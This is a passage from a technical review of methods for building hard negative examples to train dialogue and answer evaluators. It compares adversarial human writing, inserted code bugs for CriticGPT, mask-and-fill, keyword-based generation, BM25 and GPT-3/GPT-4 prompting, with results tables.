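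Kaushik and colleagues then trained several models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions. Adversarial training usually improved results on earlier test sets that people had written to fool a model, but usually worsened them on 12 datasets of other kinds. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gained 9.1 percentage points on the hardest of the earlier adversarial sets. BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions on nine of the 12 other datasets, by more than ten points on six of them.

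The questions that fooled the model were the worst training data. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, BERT gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time after training on these questions, 51.9% after training on a random sample of all the questions from the same writers, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions. The writers' choice of topics may explain some of the difference. Among 1,130 questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 among 1,130 ordinary ones. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them, which left few questions about dates in the training data.

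Adversarial data did less damage when Kaushik and colleagues mixed it with the 23,100 questions on which they had originally trained the models. Models trained on this mix matched those trained on ordinary data on more of the outside datasets. Sai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained on random and human-written negatives together.

#### Updating the model as people write

Kaushik and colleagues used fixed models, so many writers could exploit the same blind spot. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) instead retrained the model after each of 20 rounds. They worked on natural language inference and used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly. For comparison, they ran 20 rounds with a model that never changed and 20 with no model.

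Each method produced 11,000 statements. At least three other workers labelled each one without seeing the writer's label. If the three disagreed, two more labelled it, and the statement was kept only if four of the five agreed.

| Method | Statements that survived | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 7,684 | 30% |
| Fixed model | 7,102 | 35% |
| Updated model | 6,911 | 37% |

Trying to fool a model raised the rejection rate by only five to seven percentage points, and nearly a third of the statements were rejected even when the writers weren't trying to fool one. These figures also include spam and badly formed statements. Examples written against the updated model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, because people took longer to write and verify them.

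For the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the most accurate model. Its benefit then levelled off, while the adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the updated method made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The test used about 980 statements that researchers had written about the same ten paragraphs without a live model. A newer model also did best with data from the updated method, reaching 85.8% against 83.1% with ordinary data.

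The statements also contained fewer shortcuts. A classifier that saw only the statement, not the paragraph, could guess the label 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data and 69.7% of the time in the data from the updated method. Nie and colleagues' second detector had a related weakness, so the same check would be useful for dialogue negatives, to show whether the writers left cues that let a classifier identify them without seeing the context.

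However, Wallace and colleagues found no such benefit on other texts. On two outside datasets, all three methods gave about the same accuracy as the starting model, which had seen none of the new data. Kaushik and colleagues also found that adversarial writing helped mainly on material close to what people had written. For a dialogue evaluator, this suggests collecting contexts from the conversations it will judge.

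All of this work dates from 2019 to 2021, and the method gets more expensive as models improve. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, the share of statements that fooled the updated model fell over the 20 rounds. Bartolo, who led the next study, also saw a drop. His writers had fooled a RoBERTa model with 8.8% of their questions in earlier work, but fooled a stronger model with only 1.86% in the later study. Stricter checking probably accounts for part of the difference.

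### Letting a model draft the example

Writers with a success rate of 1.86% spend most of their time on examples that don't fool the model. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) tried to reduce this waste by adding a second model that suggested questions. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit it, reject it or ask for another. In some set-ups, the second model also suggested the answer. The study compared 20 set-ups and collected 2,000 validated questions with each.

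They scored the resulting question-answering models by F1, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows F1 on their hardest adversarial test and on a collection of datasets from other domains.

| Set-up | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per fooling question | F1, hardest test | F1, other domains |
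|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live model, no suggestions | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Live model, no suggestions | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Live model, likeliest suggestions first | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Live model, hardest suggestions first | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min | 30.3 | 55.2 |

(Both set-ups with suggestions also suggested answers. A question that fooled the model counts only if other workers confirmed that it was valid.)

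The fastest set-up cut the time per question by 37% and the time per question that fooled the model by 80%. It also improved the result on the hardest test, but F1 on other domains was about three points lower than when people wrote questions against the live model without help. People who edit a machine's suggestions may well produce a narrower range of questions than people who write from scratch.

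The time saving also depended on already having adversarial questions, because the model that made these suggestions was trained on an earlier set of them. When Bartolo and colleagues trained it only on ordinary questions and suggested no answers, people writing against the live model took 61 to 63 seconds per question, no faster than without help. A team with no hard negatives would therefore need to write some by hand before it could expect to save time.

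In the table, writing against a live model raised Bartolo and colleagues' F1 on other domains from 52.0 to 58.8, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found that it usually lowered accuracy on much the same datasets. The amount of data could explain the difference. Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial writing seems to help most when data are scarce, and they trained on 2,000 questions per set-up, while Kaushik and colleagues trained on more than 11,000. Bartolo and colleagues also kept every valid question, and 98% of those had failed to fool the model. It is still unclear whether adversarial writing helps on other kinds of data, but neither study gives a reason to keep only the questions that fooled the model.

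### Inserting bugs into good answers

People can also create hard negatives by damaging good answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a language model that reads a question and the code written to answer it, then points out the code's faults. Critiques are hard to grade because a grader may not know whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether the critique has missed something worse. If someone has deliberately inserted a bug, the grader knows at least one thing that a good critique must mention.

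McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Each contractor then ranked four critiques of the damaged code, three from language models and one made from the contractor's own description. A reward model learned to predict these rankings and supplied the reward for training CriticGPT.

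The original code and the damaged version form a contrast pair, meaning two responses to the same context that differ mainly in the property being judged. A hard negative from DailyDialog++ differs from a good reply in almost every word, which gives an evaluator more shortcuts for telling them apart. McAleese and colleagues checked whether the damage left obvious traces by training classifiers to tell damaged code from good code, and small models struggled.

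Inserted bugs still differed from natural ones. They were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, partly because the natural bugs in the comparison were ones that a person had already caught. On inserted bugs, graders preferred model-written critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. CriticGPT had also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The avoidance of dates may have caused a similar gap in Kaushik and colleagues' study.

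Even so, the training carried over to other material better than adversarial question writing did. Versions of CriticGPT trained without inserted bugs did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although GPT-4, not people, graded that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the known bugs helped by making the contractors' rankings more consistent. They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors reviewing the answer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered its rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer gave only 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating.

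McAleese and colleagues did not publish how long it took to insert a bug or what share of the bugs failed checking. Their contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about fifty minutes to critique one answer, but that is a different task. Such contractors cost far more per hour than crowdworkers, and the bugs they inserted still did not match the mistakes that models make. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs instead, because those bugs should be closer to a model's own errors.

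## Generating negatives by corruption and keywords, and the comparison with human writing

Damaging a good answer with a program costs far less than paying a contractor to do it. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) cites an early case from 2020, in which BLEURT's developers made training data for their text-generation metric by masking and refilling words, dropping words, and translating sentences into another language and back.

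Gupta and colleagues built two generators of this kind for dialogue. They compared the generated negatives with random negatives, negatives from three simpler automatic methods, and the human-written negatives of DailyDialog++. They also tested the resulting evaluators against 1,500 human ratings, a comparison missing from the DailyDialog++ experiments.

### Seven kinds of error

Gupta and colleagues' seven types of error all occur in replies that stay close to the context but are wrong. The last column shows whether each type is common in chatbots that generate text, in retrieval systems that pick an existing reply, or in both.

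| Error | Context | Bad reply | Common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | Someone is happy that the listener is okay | "My friend is always happy." | Both |
| Wrong time | Someone asks about plans for Monday | "Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary." | Retrieval |
| Contradictory or extraneous detail | A guest regrets coming, and the other speaker asks about the stay | "I enjoyed the concert a lot." | Both |
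| Wrong speaker | An interviewer asks what salary the applicant expects | "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary." | Retrieval |
| Doesn't follow | A waiter asks what the customer wants as a main course | "I know very well how to make noodles" | Both |
| Wrong approach | Someone can't find the paper clips | "Ok, great work." | Both |
| Broken language | A customer asks about mixed drinks | "This order is divided by 16 divided for main main ones of order." | Generation |

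An evaluator that relies on shared topic can miss any of these. Broken language is mainly a problem for chatbots that write their own replies, because retrieval systems usually return sentences that people wrote.

### Mask-and-fill

The first generator, called mask-and-fill, replaces parts of an existing utterance:

1. The program collects utterances related to the context. These are the good replies, the earlier messages in the conversation, and similar replies from other conversations.
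2. It blanks out at least two randomly chosen spans in each utterance. A span can be a word, a phrase or a sentence.
3. A model based on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fills the blanks. During training it saw the correct context, but now it sees the context of an unrelated conversation.
4. Filters remove results that may still be good replies.
5. Another GPT-2 model scores the remaining results for fluency, and the program keeps the best five.

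In one example, a hotel guest's reply about enjoying the stay becomes one about enjoying "the marriage". The new version keeps the form of a proper answer, so an evaluator has to detect that the guest is talking about the wrong thing.

If the model replaced "hotel" with "inn", the reply would still be good but would be labelled as a negative example. To prevent this, the program forbids the model from reusing the words just removed and divides the probability of the ten words most similar to them by 100. It also skips utterances with fewer than two content words and discards results that differ too little from the original.

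Gupta and colleagues also tried keeping the words most relevant to the context and masking the rest. This removed about half of each reply, and the refilled text was mostly clumsy. An evaluator trained on it reached 85.43% accuracy on human-written negatives, compared with 87.45% for one trained with random masking.

### Writing from keywords

The second generator is a GPT-2 dialogue model that Gupta and colleagues trained to write a whole reply from a context and a few keywords that the reply should use. To make a negative, they give the model the history of an unrelated conversation, along with one to three keywords from the real context.

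For example, someone asks how long it took to get a license. The program gives the model the keyword "license" and a conversation about visiting the park, and the model writes "We will bring our license and documents." The reply shares a word with the question, but its speaker, purpose and other details fit the park conversation.

In a variant called Key-sem, each keyword has a 0.5 probability of being replaced with a word of related meaning, such as "christmas" with "holidays". The negative can then share the context's topic without repeating its words. Below, "the keyword method" means this variant.

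Gupta and colleagues published negatives from each source for the same contexts. In one context, Steven has just asked Julia for the fifth time to marry him.

| Source | Negative |
|---|---|
| Random | "It's better to go somewhere else." |
| Human-written | "Follow these five tips, and you'll write a winning project proposal every time." |
| Mask-and-fill | "There you are. I'll have to make my own lunch!" |
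| Keyword method | "And what about the potatoes? Steven, i don't know." |

The human writer puns on "proposal" and "five". The keyword method produces an odder reply, which uses the right name and sounds hesitant, as Julia might, but contains a question about potatoes.

### Three simpler methods

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Here the query is the context *C*, and the program takes the highest-ranked replies from other conversations as negatives. In its usual form, the score of a reply *r* is

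$$\text{BM25}(C,r)=\sum_{t\in C}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,r)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,r)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|r|/\bar{\ell}\right)}$$

where *f*(*t*, *r*) is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the reply, IDF(*t*) is larger for rarer words, |*r*| is the reply's length, and ℓ̄ is the average length. The constants *k*<sub>1</sub> and *b* limit the effects of repetition and length. A reply that shares "acrobatics" with the context therefore scores much higher than one that shares "the".

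Semi-hard sampling also picks existing replies, but it compares meanings using sentence embeddings. It selects negatives by how their similarity scores compare with the good reply's, using a margin of 0.07. The margin is presumably meant to keep out replies that are good enough to be correct.

Token substitution applies fixed rules to a good reply. It swaps pronouns, names or numbers, negates a sentence, or adds noise. For example, negation might turn "Yes, the last one leaves after midnight" into "Yes, the last one does not leave after midnight."

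### Accuracy and correlation give different rankings

Each training set combined five random negatives per context with five from the method being tested. The random-only set would therefore have had ten random negatives, so the comparison controls for the number of negatives, which Sai and colleagues' experiment did not.

The table gives the results for BERT-based evaluators. The first two columns of figures are accuracies on the two DailyDialog++ test sets, and the last two are correlations with the human ratings.

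| Source of the added negatives | Human-written test | Random test | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.82% | 89.34% | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| Semi-hard | 79.05% | 89.32% | 0.299 | 0.315 |
| Token substitution | 77.23% | 88.60% | 0.324 | 0.388 |
| BM25 | 84.42% | 87.68% | 0.310 | 0.350 |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.45% | 88.32% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Keyword method | 87.02% | 89.31% | 0.382 | 0.401 |
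| Human-written | 91.22% | 88.04% | 0.348 | 0.371 |

Human-written negatives gave the best result on the human-written test. Mask-and-fill closed 72% of the gap between random and human-written negatives, the keyword method 69% and BM25 49%. Evaluators built on ELECTRA gave almost the same results. No source of hard negatives lowered the score on the random test by more than two points.

The keyword method had the highest Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings, while human-written negatives fell to second on Pearson and third on Spearman. Token substitution had the second-highest Spearman correlation, although its accuracy on the human-written test was the lowest, slightly below that of random negatives.

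Accuracy on human-written negatives was therefore a poor predictor of agreement with people. The ranking of the seven sources by that accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by Pearson correlation, and only 0.29 with their ranking by Spearman correlation.

### Why the order changes

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy test favours human-written negatives, because the test's own negatives come from the same annotation project. An evaluator trained on human-written negatives learns from the same puns and borrowed phrases that appear in the test. The ratings, by contrast, are mostly for replies from dialogue systems, which make different mistakes.

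Token substitution is the best evidence for this explanation. A negated sentence or a swapped name is very different from a reply that takes "piece of cake" literally, so training on such changes doesn't help on the human-written test. But token substitution imitates factual inconsistencies and contradictions, which Gupta and colleagues note are more common in real system outputs than in that test.

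The keyword method covers a wider range of errors. Its replies take their speaker, time and purpose from the wrong conversation, and GPT-2's mistakes add broken language. When Gupta and colleagues sorted the hard negatives that evaluators had wrongly accepted, the keyword method did better on contradictory or extraneous details, while mask-and-fill did better on replies that don't follow or come from the wrong speaker.

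The keyword method's lead over human writing may have other causes. Human-written negatives exist for only 9,259 of the 16,900 training contexts, while the automatic methods could cover all of them. That would give the automatic methods 84,500 hard negatives against 46,295. The lead is also only 0.034 in Pearson correlation, and the later section on testing new negatives covers whether chance could explain it.

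All the evaluators gave low scores to good replies that answer indirectly, such as "It is supposed to rain this week" in response to an invitation to a concert. Hard negatives may well encourage this weakness, because many of them are replies on a related topic that don't address the question directly.

### What the 1,500 ratings contain

Gupta and colleagues pooled ratings from three sources, all for conversations from DailyDialog:

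| Ratings | What people rated | Where the replies came from |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Whether the reply was sensible | Two versions of HRED, an older type of neural network |
| 700 | Quality | Six models, from early neural networks to GPT-2 |
| 200 | Quality | 100 from a retrieval system and 100 from people |

An evaluator can show a positive correlation with human ratings on the pooled data even if it can't rank replies from the same source. It only has to score human-written replies higher than replies from HRED, because people also tend to prefer the human-written ones. Gupta and colleagues scaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, but this doesn't remove such differences between sources. They did not report separate correlations for the three sources.

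All of the conversations are everyday small talk, and an evaluator's performance on them may not carry over to other kinds of dialogue. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) report in *MDD-Eval* that DEB's Spearman correlation was 0.486 on ratings of DailyDialog replies but only 0.116 on ratings from TopicalChat, where people discuss facts they have been given.

### Later experiments with the same or similar methods

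In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) reran most of these methods using only the 9,259 contexts that have human-written negatives, so that every method had the same number of contexts. Their evaluators ranked one good reply against five negatives, and the table shows how often the good reply came first when the negatives were human-written. Random guessing would put it first 16.7% of the time.

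| Source of the added negatives | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.4% | 65.8% | 70.5% |
| Semi-hard | 67.2% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Keyword method | 84.2% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Mask-and-fill | 85.6% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Human-written | 95.4% | 95.5% | 96.7% |

BM25 did about as well as the two generators with BERT and RoBERTa, and better with ELECTRA. This weakens the case for building a generator, at least for this test, since BM25 needs no training. On random negatives, however, BM25 did worse than mask-and-fill: BERT put the good reply first 84.5% of the time with BM25 and 86.9% with mask-and-fill. Human-written negatives beat the best of these automatic methods by seven to ten points, but the test again favoured them. Lee and colleagues did not measure correlation with human ratings.

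(Gupta and colleagues ran a ranking test too, but their BERT figures can't be right as printed. The share of good replies ranked first is higher than the mean reciprocal rank, an average that gives 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, and so can never be lower than that share. The two columns are probably swapped.)

Better evidence on human ratings comes from Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Negative Samples by Manipulating Golden Responses*. They also mask and refill words in a good reply, but they choose the words that depend most on the conversation. For each word *x<sub>i</sub>*, a language model estimates its probability with and without the history *c*, given the rest of the reply *r*<sub>/i</sub>:

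$$\text{score}(x_i)=\log P(x_i\mid c,\,r_{/i})-\log P(x_i\mid r_{/i})$$

If the history makes "vacation" four times as likely, the word's score is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The program masks every word that scores above 0.5, about 27% of words on average, and the language model fills the gaps without the history as input. For example, "What's wrong with heading out with Mark for vacation?" becomes "What's wrong? Go out with Mark for dinner."

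Park and colleagues trained BERT evaluators on DailyDialog with two negatives per context and tested them against ratings of replies from two datasets. Gupta and colleagues pooled the same DailyDialog ratings with two other sources. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman.

| Two negatives per context | DailyDialog | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Both random | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.58 |
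| One random, one with shuffled words | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.59 |
| One random, one with randomly chosen words refilled | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.59 |
| One random, one with history-dependent words refilled | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.66 |

Each evaluator had the same number of negatives, so quantity can't explain the gain. Shuffling words also breaks grammar but didn't help, so GPT-2's bad grammar is probably not the only reason the keyword method worked. The gains may be slightly inflated, because Park and colleagues tried four thresholds and kept the one that gave the best agreement with human ratings.

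Choosing which words to replace based on their dependence on the conversation history helped much more on PersonaChat than on DailyDialog. This is consistent with the failure of Gupta and colleagues' selective masking, which kept the words most relevant to the context and replaced the others. Useful negatives seem to come from replacing the words that connect a reply to its conversation.

### How often the generated replies are acceptable

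Gupta and colleagues had three annotators check 500 negatives from each of five sources. The annotators found 2 acceptable replies among the human-written negatives, 3 from mask-and-fill, 4 from the keyword method, 5 among the random negatives and 10 from BM25. BM25's higher rate makes sense because it searches for replies that resemble the context and will sometimes find an acceptable one.

These rates look too low. Sai and colleagues' annotators failed to confirm 5% of random negatives as irrelevant, compared with 1% here. One of Gupta and colleagues' published examples is also doubtful. After someone offers to clean the table, mask-and-fill produces "Oh, thank you. You have helped a lot." This is a good reply, and training on it as a negative would teach the evaluator to reject it.

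Refilled replies look less clearly negative when people rate them on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Park and colleagues had people rate replies to 40 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. Good replies averaged 4.65, random negatives 1.19 and refilled replies 2.51. Many of the refilled replies are partly acceptable, yet they get the same training label as random negatives. Park and colleagues' evaluator also gave most replies a score near 0 or 1, even when people had given them middling ratings.

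A classifier can filter out some of the mislabelled examples. Zhang and colleagues trained one on DailyDialog++ and used it to label replies from mask-and-fill and other automatic methods as relevant, random or adversarial. They kept only the replies it labelled with at least 70% confidence, then trained a new evaluator on them. The new evaluator's average Spearman correlation over six sets of ratings was 7 points higher than the best earlier metric's. That result is for the whole system, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from mask-and-fill.

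### Does the result hold for newer chatbots?

The evaluators in Gupta and colleagues' comparison are small by current standards, and the rated systems date from 2020 or earlier. By 2024, prompted language models had overtaken such evaluators. *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics* (Vasselli and Watanabe, 2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.703 for GPT-4 on the DailyDialog ratings that Park and colleagues used, compared with 0.56 for Park and colleagues' best evaluator.

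The errors have also changed. In *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024), three annotators read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They found no problems with fluency, but they did find incoherence and failures of common sense. GPT-4 was not good at detecting these. With three prompts, its scores correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the annotators' coherence labels. *Soda-Eval* (2024) likewise describes contradictions and lack of common sense as the main errors in such dialogues, and irrelevant replies as rare.

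Negatives with broken language or a complete change of topic are therefore probably less useful than they were in 2021. Contradictions still matter, which may be a reason to prefer token substitution and the keyword method to human-written puns. But GPT-2's contradictions are often crude, and an evaluator trained on them might miss contradictions in a fluent chatbot's responses.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on the outputs of current models. *Emphasising Structured Information* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) retested the mask-and-fill evaluator on DailyDialog++ and found a Pearson correlation of 0.190, compared with 0.324 for DEB and 0.432 for a prompted GPT-4. The gap between the mask-and-fill evaluator and DEB is weak evidence about their negatives, because DEB was also trained on Reddit data.

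The nearest test on newer text is by Zhao and colleagues, who collected human ratings for 1,800 replies, including some written by GPT-4 and revised by native speakers. Their small evaluator's scores correlated with these ratings at above 0.6 on all three datasets. However, they trained it on human-written negatives for DailyDialog++ and on GPT-4 negatives for the other two datasets, so the source of the negatives changed along with the conversations. The test replies, some of them deliberately bad, also came from the same collections as the training replies. This gave the evaluator the same advantage that human-written negatives had in Gupta and colleagues' accuracy test.

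## Prompting a language model to write adversarial responses

Mask-and-fill and the keyword method both depend on a GPT-2 model trained for the job. A larger language model can write hard negatives from an instruction and a few examples, with no extra training. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the method PNEG, short for prompt-based negative response generation.

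### How PNEG works

Lee and colleagues ran PNEG on the same 9,259 DailyDialog++ contexts as the earlier automatic methods. It has four steps:

1. For each target context, a program draws two contexts at random from DailyDialog++, along with the five negatives that people wrote for each. These negatives are the seed examples.
2. The program puts the seed examples and the target context into one prompt.
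3. GPT-3 continues the prompt with five new negatives. If the output contains repeated phrases, strings of underscores or broken numbering, the program asks for another.
4. A selection model, which ranks candidate replies, trains on 11 candidates per context: one good reply, five random negatives and the five generated ones.

The prompt has this structure:

- the first seed context, under the heading "Dialogue context"
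- the instruction "Create five irrelevant responses containing keywords of the given dialogue context"
- the five human-written negatives for that context, numbered
- the second seed context, with the same instruction and its own five negatives
- the target context and the instruction again, followed by "1."

The prompt ends where the natural continuation is a new list, not a sixth item, so GPT-3 writes a list like the two above it. The output depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. When Lee and colleagues replaced "irrelevant" with "negative", GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative replies, and when they removed the request for keywords, the output got worse.

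In one example, a man tells his friend Paul that a company has called him for an interview. Paul tells him he needs to prepare, and the man asks, "How?" One of GPT-3's negatives for Paul's reply is "You are probably thinking that I could not do well in the interview, right?", which would make sense only from the man. Another is "To be honest man, I don't know what to say." Paul could easily have given that answer, so it looks like a false negative.

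### How close PNEG comes to human writing

The table shows how often the selection model ranked the good reply first when the other five candidates were human-written negatives. The second row gives the best result among BM25, mask-and-fill and the keyword method.

| Source of the added negatives | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.4% | 65.8% | 70.5% |
| Best earlier automatic method | 85.7% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
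| PNEG | 93.7% | 94.2% | 95.1% |
| Human-written | 95.4% | 95.5% | 96.7% |
| Share of the gap closed by PNEG | 94% | 96% | 94% |

The last row gives the share of the gap between random and human-written negatives that PNEG closes. For BERT, this is (93.7 − 67.4) / (95.4 − 67.4) = 94%. The best earlier methods closed 65% to 74% of the gap.

The remaining difference looks larger when measured in mistakes. BERT ranked a bad reply first 4.6% of the time after training on human-written negatives and 6.3% of the time after training on PNEG's, which is 37% more mistakes. RoBERTa made 29% more mistakes with PNEG's negatives, and ELECTRA made 48% more.

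This test also favours PNEG over the other automatic methods, because PNEG's seed examples come from the same annotation project as the test negatives and its instruction describes what those annotators had to write. Lee and colleagues chose the seeds so that GPT-3 would imitate the patterns in the human-written negatives.

They also tested PNEG on PersonaChat, where strangers chat using assigned personalities. PersonaChat has no human-written negatives, so they used a line copied from the conversation as one of the wrong candidates. The selection model put the good reply first 31.6% of the time after training on random negatives, 63.7% with BM25 and 68.4% with PNEG. The seeds still came from DailyDialog++, so examples from one kind of conversation can evidently help with another. On PersonaChat's random negatives, however, training with PNEG scored 77.4%, four points lower than training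 on random negatives alone.

### How many human-written examples PNEG needs

Lee and colleagues then cut down the pool from which the program draws its seed contexts. Each prompt still contained two of them.

| Seed contexts in the pool | Human-written test | Random test |
|---|---|---|
| 9,259 | 94.1% | 87.7% |
| 926 | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| 93 | 93.6% | 84.5% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 84.3% |
| 9, plus PNEG's own output | 89.9% | 85.2% |

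PNEG scored almost as well on the human-written test with nine contexts, which had 45 human-written negatives in total, as with all 9,259. The difference of 0.3 points is too small to be meaningful, because the standard version's score varied by more than that across three of the paper's own experiments (93.7%, 94.1% and 92.8%). The drop of 3.4 points on random negatives is more likely to be real. With so few seeds, GPT-3 probably produced a narrower range of negatives, although Lee and colleagues did not measure this.

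In the last row, the program kept adding PNEG's output to the pool of seeds to increase variety, but this lowered the score on human-written negatives by almost four points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples matters more than their diversity. In one of their published samples, an employer tells an applicant why he failed an interview, and the version with recycled seeds produces the reply "Here is the money I owe you", which is hardly different from a random negative. This suggests that quality fell because GPT-3 imitated such replies and moved further from the context each time.

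The number of seed contexts in each prompt mattered more than the size of the pool. The score on human-written negatives was 84.1% with no seed contexts, 89.3% with one and 92.8% with two. Without examples, GPT-3 sometimes copied lines from the conversation or wrote a good reply. For example, after an employer explained why an applicant was rejected, one of its "irrelevant" responses for the applicant was "Thanks for telling me at least a reason."

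GPT-3 also tended to write longer negatives when the examples in its prompt were longer. The correlation was stronger for the examples nearest the end of the prompt (Pearson 0.34) than for earlier ones (0.15). Human-written negatives in DailyDialog++ are longer than good replies, so a generator that imitates them may reproduce that difference, and an evaluator could then use length as a shortcut.

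### Errors and costs

Three people checked 500 responses from each of three sources and sorted them into random negatives, hard negatives and false negatives. Ties counted as random negatives.

| Source | Random | Hard | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-fill | 56.6% | 41.0% | 2.4% |
| PNEG | 43.6% | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Human-written | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1.4% |

PNEG produced hard negatives as often as human writers did, but three times as many false negatives, which are good replies labelled as bad. Across 46,295 training responses, these rates would give about 1,900 false negatives from PNEG and about 650 from human writers. The checkers also classed nearly half of the human-written responses as "random", so writers who followed the annotation instructions often produced responses that readers found plainly irrelevant.

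Generation took an average of 4.28 seconds and cost $0.03 per context, so all 9,259 contexts would have cost about $280 and taken 11 hours if run one at a time. Lee and colleagues put this at about a tenth of the cost of human writing, which implies roughly six cents for each human-written negative. Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents for a single question before any bonus, so six cents seems low for a response that one person writes and three others check, and the real saving was probably larger.

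Because negatives are cheap to generate with a language model, a developer can also cover more conversation contexts. When Lee and colleagues added PNEG negatives for 10,000 more contexts, the score on the human-written test rose from 94.1% to 95.0%, close to the 95.4% reached with human-written negatives for the original contexts. Adding 20,000 contexts brought no further gain.

### GPT-4 as the writer: SLIDE and DRE

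PNEG's results only concern ranking, so they don't show whether generated negatives make an evaluator agree better with human ratings. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) came closer to answering this in *SLIDE*. They had GPT-4 write five good replies and five hard negatives for each of about 4,000 contexts, half from PersonaChat and half from TopicalChat. The prompt repeated the DailyDialog++ annotators' instructions almost word for word, including the example of "flexibility" and "injuries" occurring near "acrobatics", and added responses to one sample conversation.

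For a conversation about *Black Panther* being one of the best films of 2018, GPT-4 wrote a reply about an especially good pizza the speaker had eaten that year in an Italian restaurant. The human annotators wrote the same kind of pun on the context.

Zhao and colleagues checked the responses in three ways. A language model judged whether the good replies were valid, and GPT-4 rewrote the ones that failed. Annotators then read 1,200 responses and found over 98% appropriate to their contexts. A classifier trained on DailyDialog++ labelled the new responses with 83% accuracy on PersonaChat and 85% on TopicalChat, compared with 88% on DailyDialog++ itself. GPT-4's negatives therefore resemble human-written ones closely enough for the same classifier to recognise most of them.

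The 98% figure is less informative than it looks because it combines good replies and negatives. "Appropriate" is an odd description of a response meant to be irrelevant, so the annotators were presumably judging whether each response deserved its label. Such a high rate also depends on the task. *PADMÉ* (2026) generated pairs of better and worse outputs for testing evaluators of AI agents, and people agreed with the intended label for only 73.3% of the pairs, or 84.6% after automatic filtering.

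#### The small model

Zhao and colleagues then trained their 66-million-parameter model on these responses. It turns each context and response into a vector and learns from triplets of a context *c*, a good reply *g* and a hard negative *n*. With *d* for cosine distance, the triplet loss is

$$L = \max\big(d(c,g) - d(c,n) + 0.5,\; 0\big)$$

If the good reply is at distance 0.3 from the context and the negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.2. Training moves the good reply closer and the negative further away until the gap between their distances reaches 0.5. A negative that already has this gap adds nothing to the loss, so random negatives would soon stop being useful here too.

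A second stage splits each response vector into a part that helps with classification and a part treated as noise, and a classifier estimates the probability that the response is good. The final score is 1 − *s<sub>d</sub>* + *s<sub>p</sub>*, where *s<sub>d</sub>* is the distance from the context, rescaled from 0 to 1, and *s<sub>p</sub>* is the classifier's probability.

SLIDE combines this score with one from a prompted language model. It uses the small model's score if that is at least 0.5, and otherwise the language model's score or the average of the two. DRE, its 2025 successor by Zhao and colleagues, puts the small model's output into the language model's prompt, then multiplies the language model's score by a factor based on the same output. Generating the responses for DRE cost about $1,000, or 16 to 25 cents per context, depending on which of the paper's conflicting dataset sizes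 is right. The cost per context covers ten responses and the automatic checks.

### Correlation with human ratings

Three annotators rated 600 responses from each dataset on naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. Each cell gives the Pearson and then the Spearman correlation with the average rating. The small model's negative examples were written by humans for DailyDialog++ and by GPT-4 for the other two datasets.

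| Evaluator | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.728 / 0.666 | 0.711 / 0.707 | 0.741 / 0.727 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.709 / 0.666 | 0.737 / 0.729 | 0.745 / 0.736 |
| SLIDE with GPT-4 | 0.773 / 0.704 | 0.713 / 0.709 | 0.711 / 0.722 |
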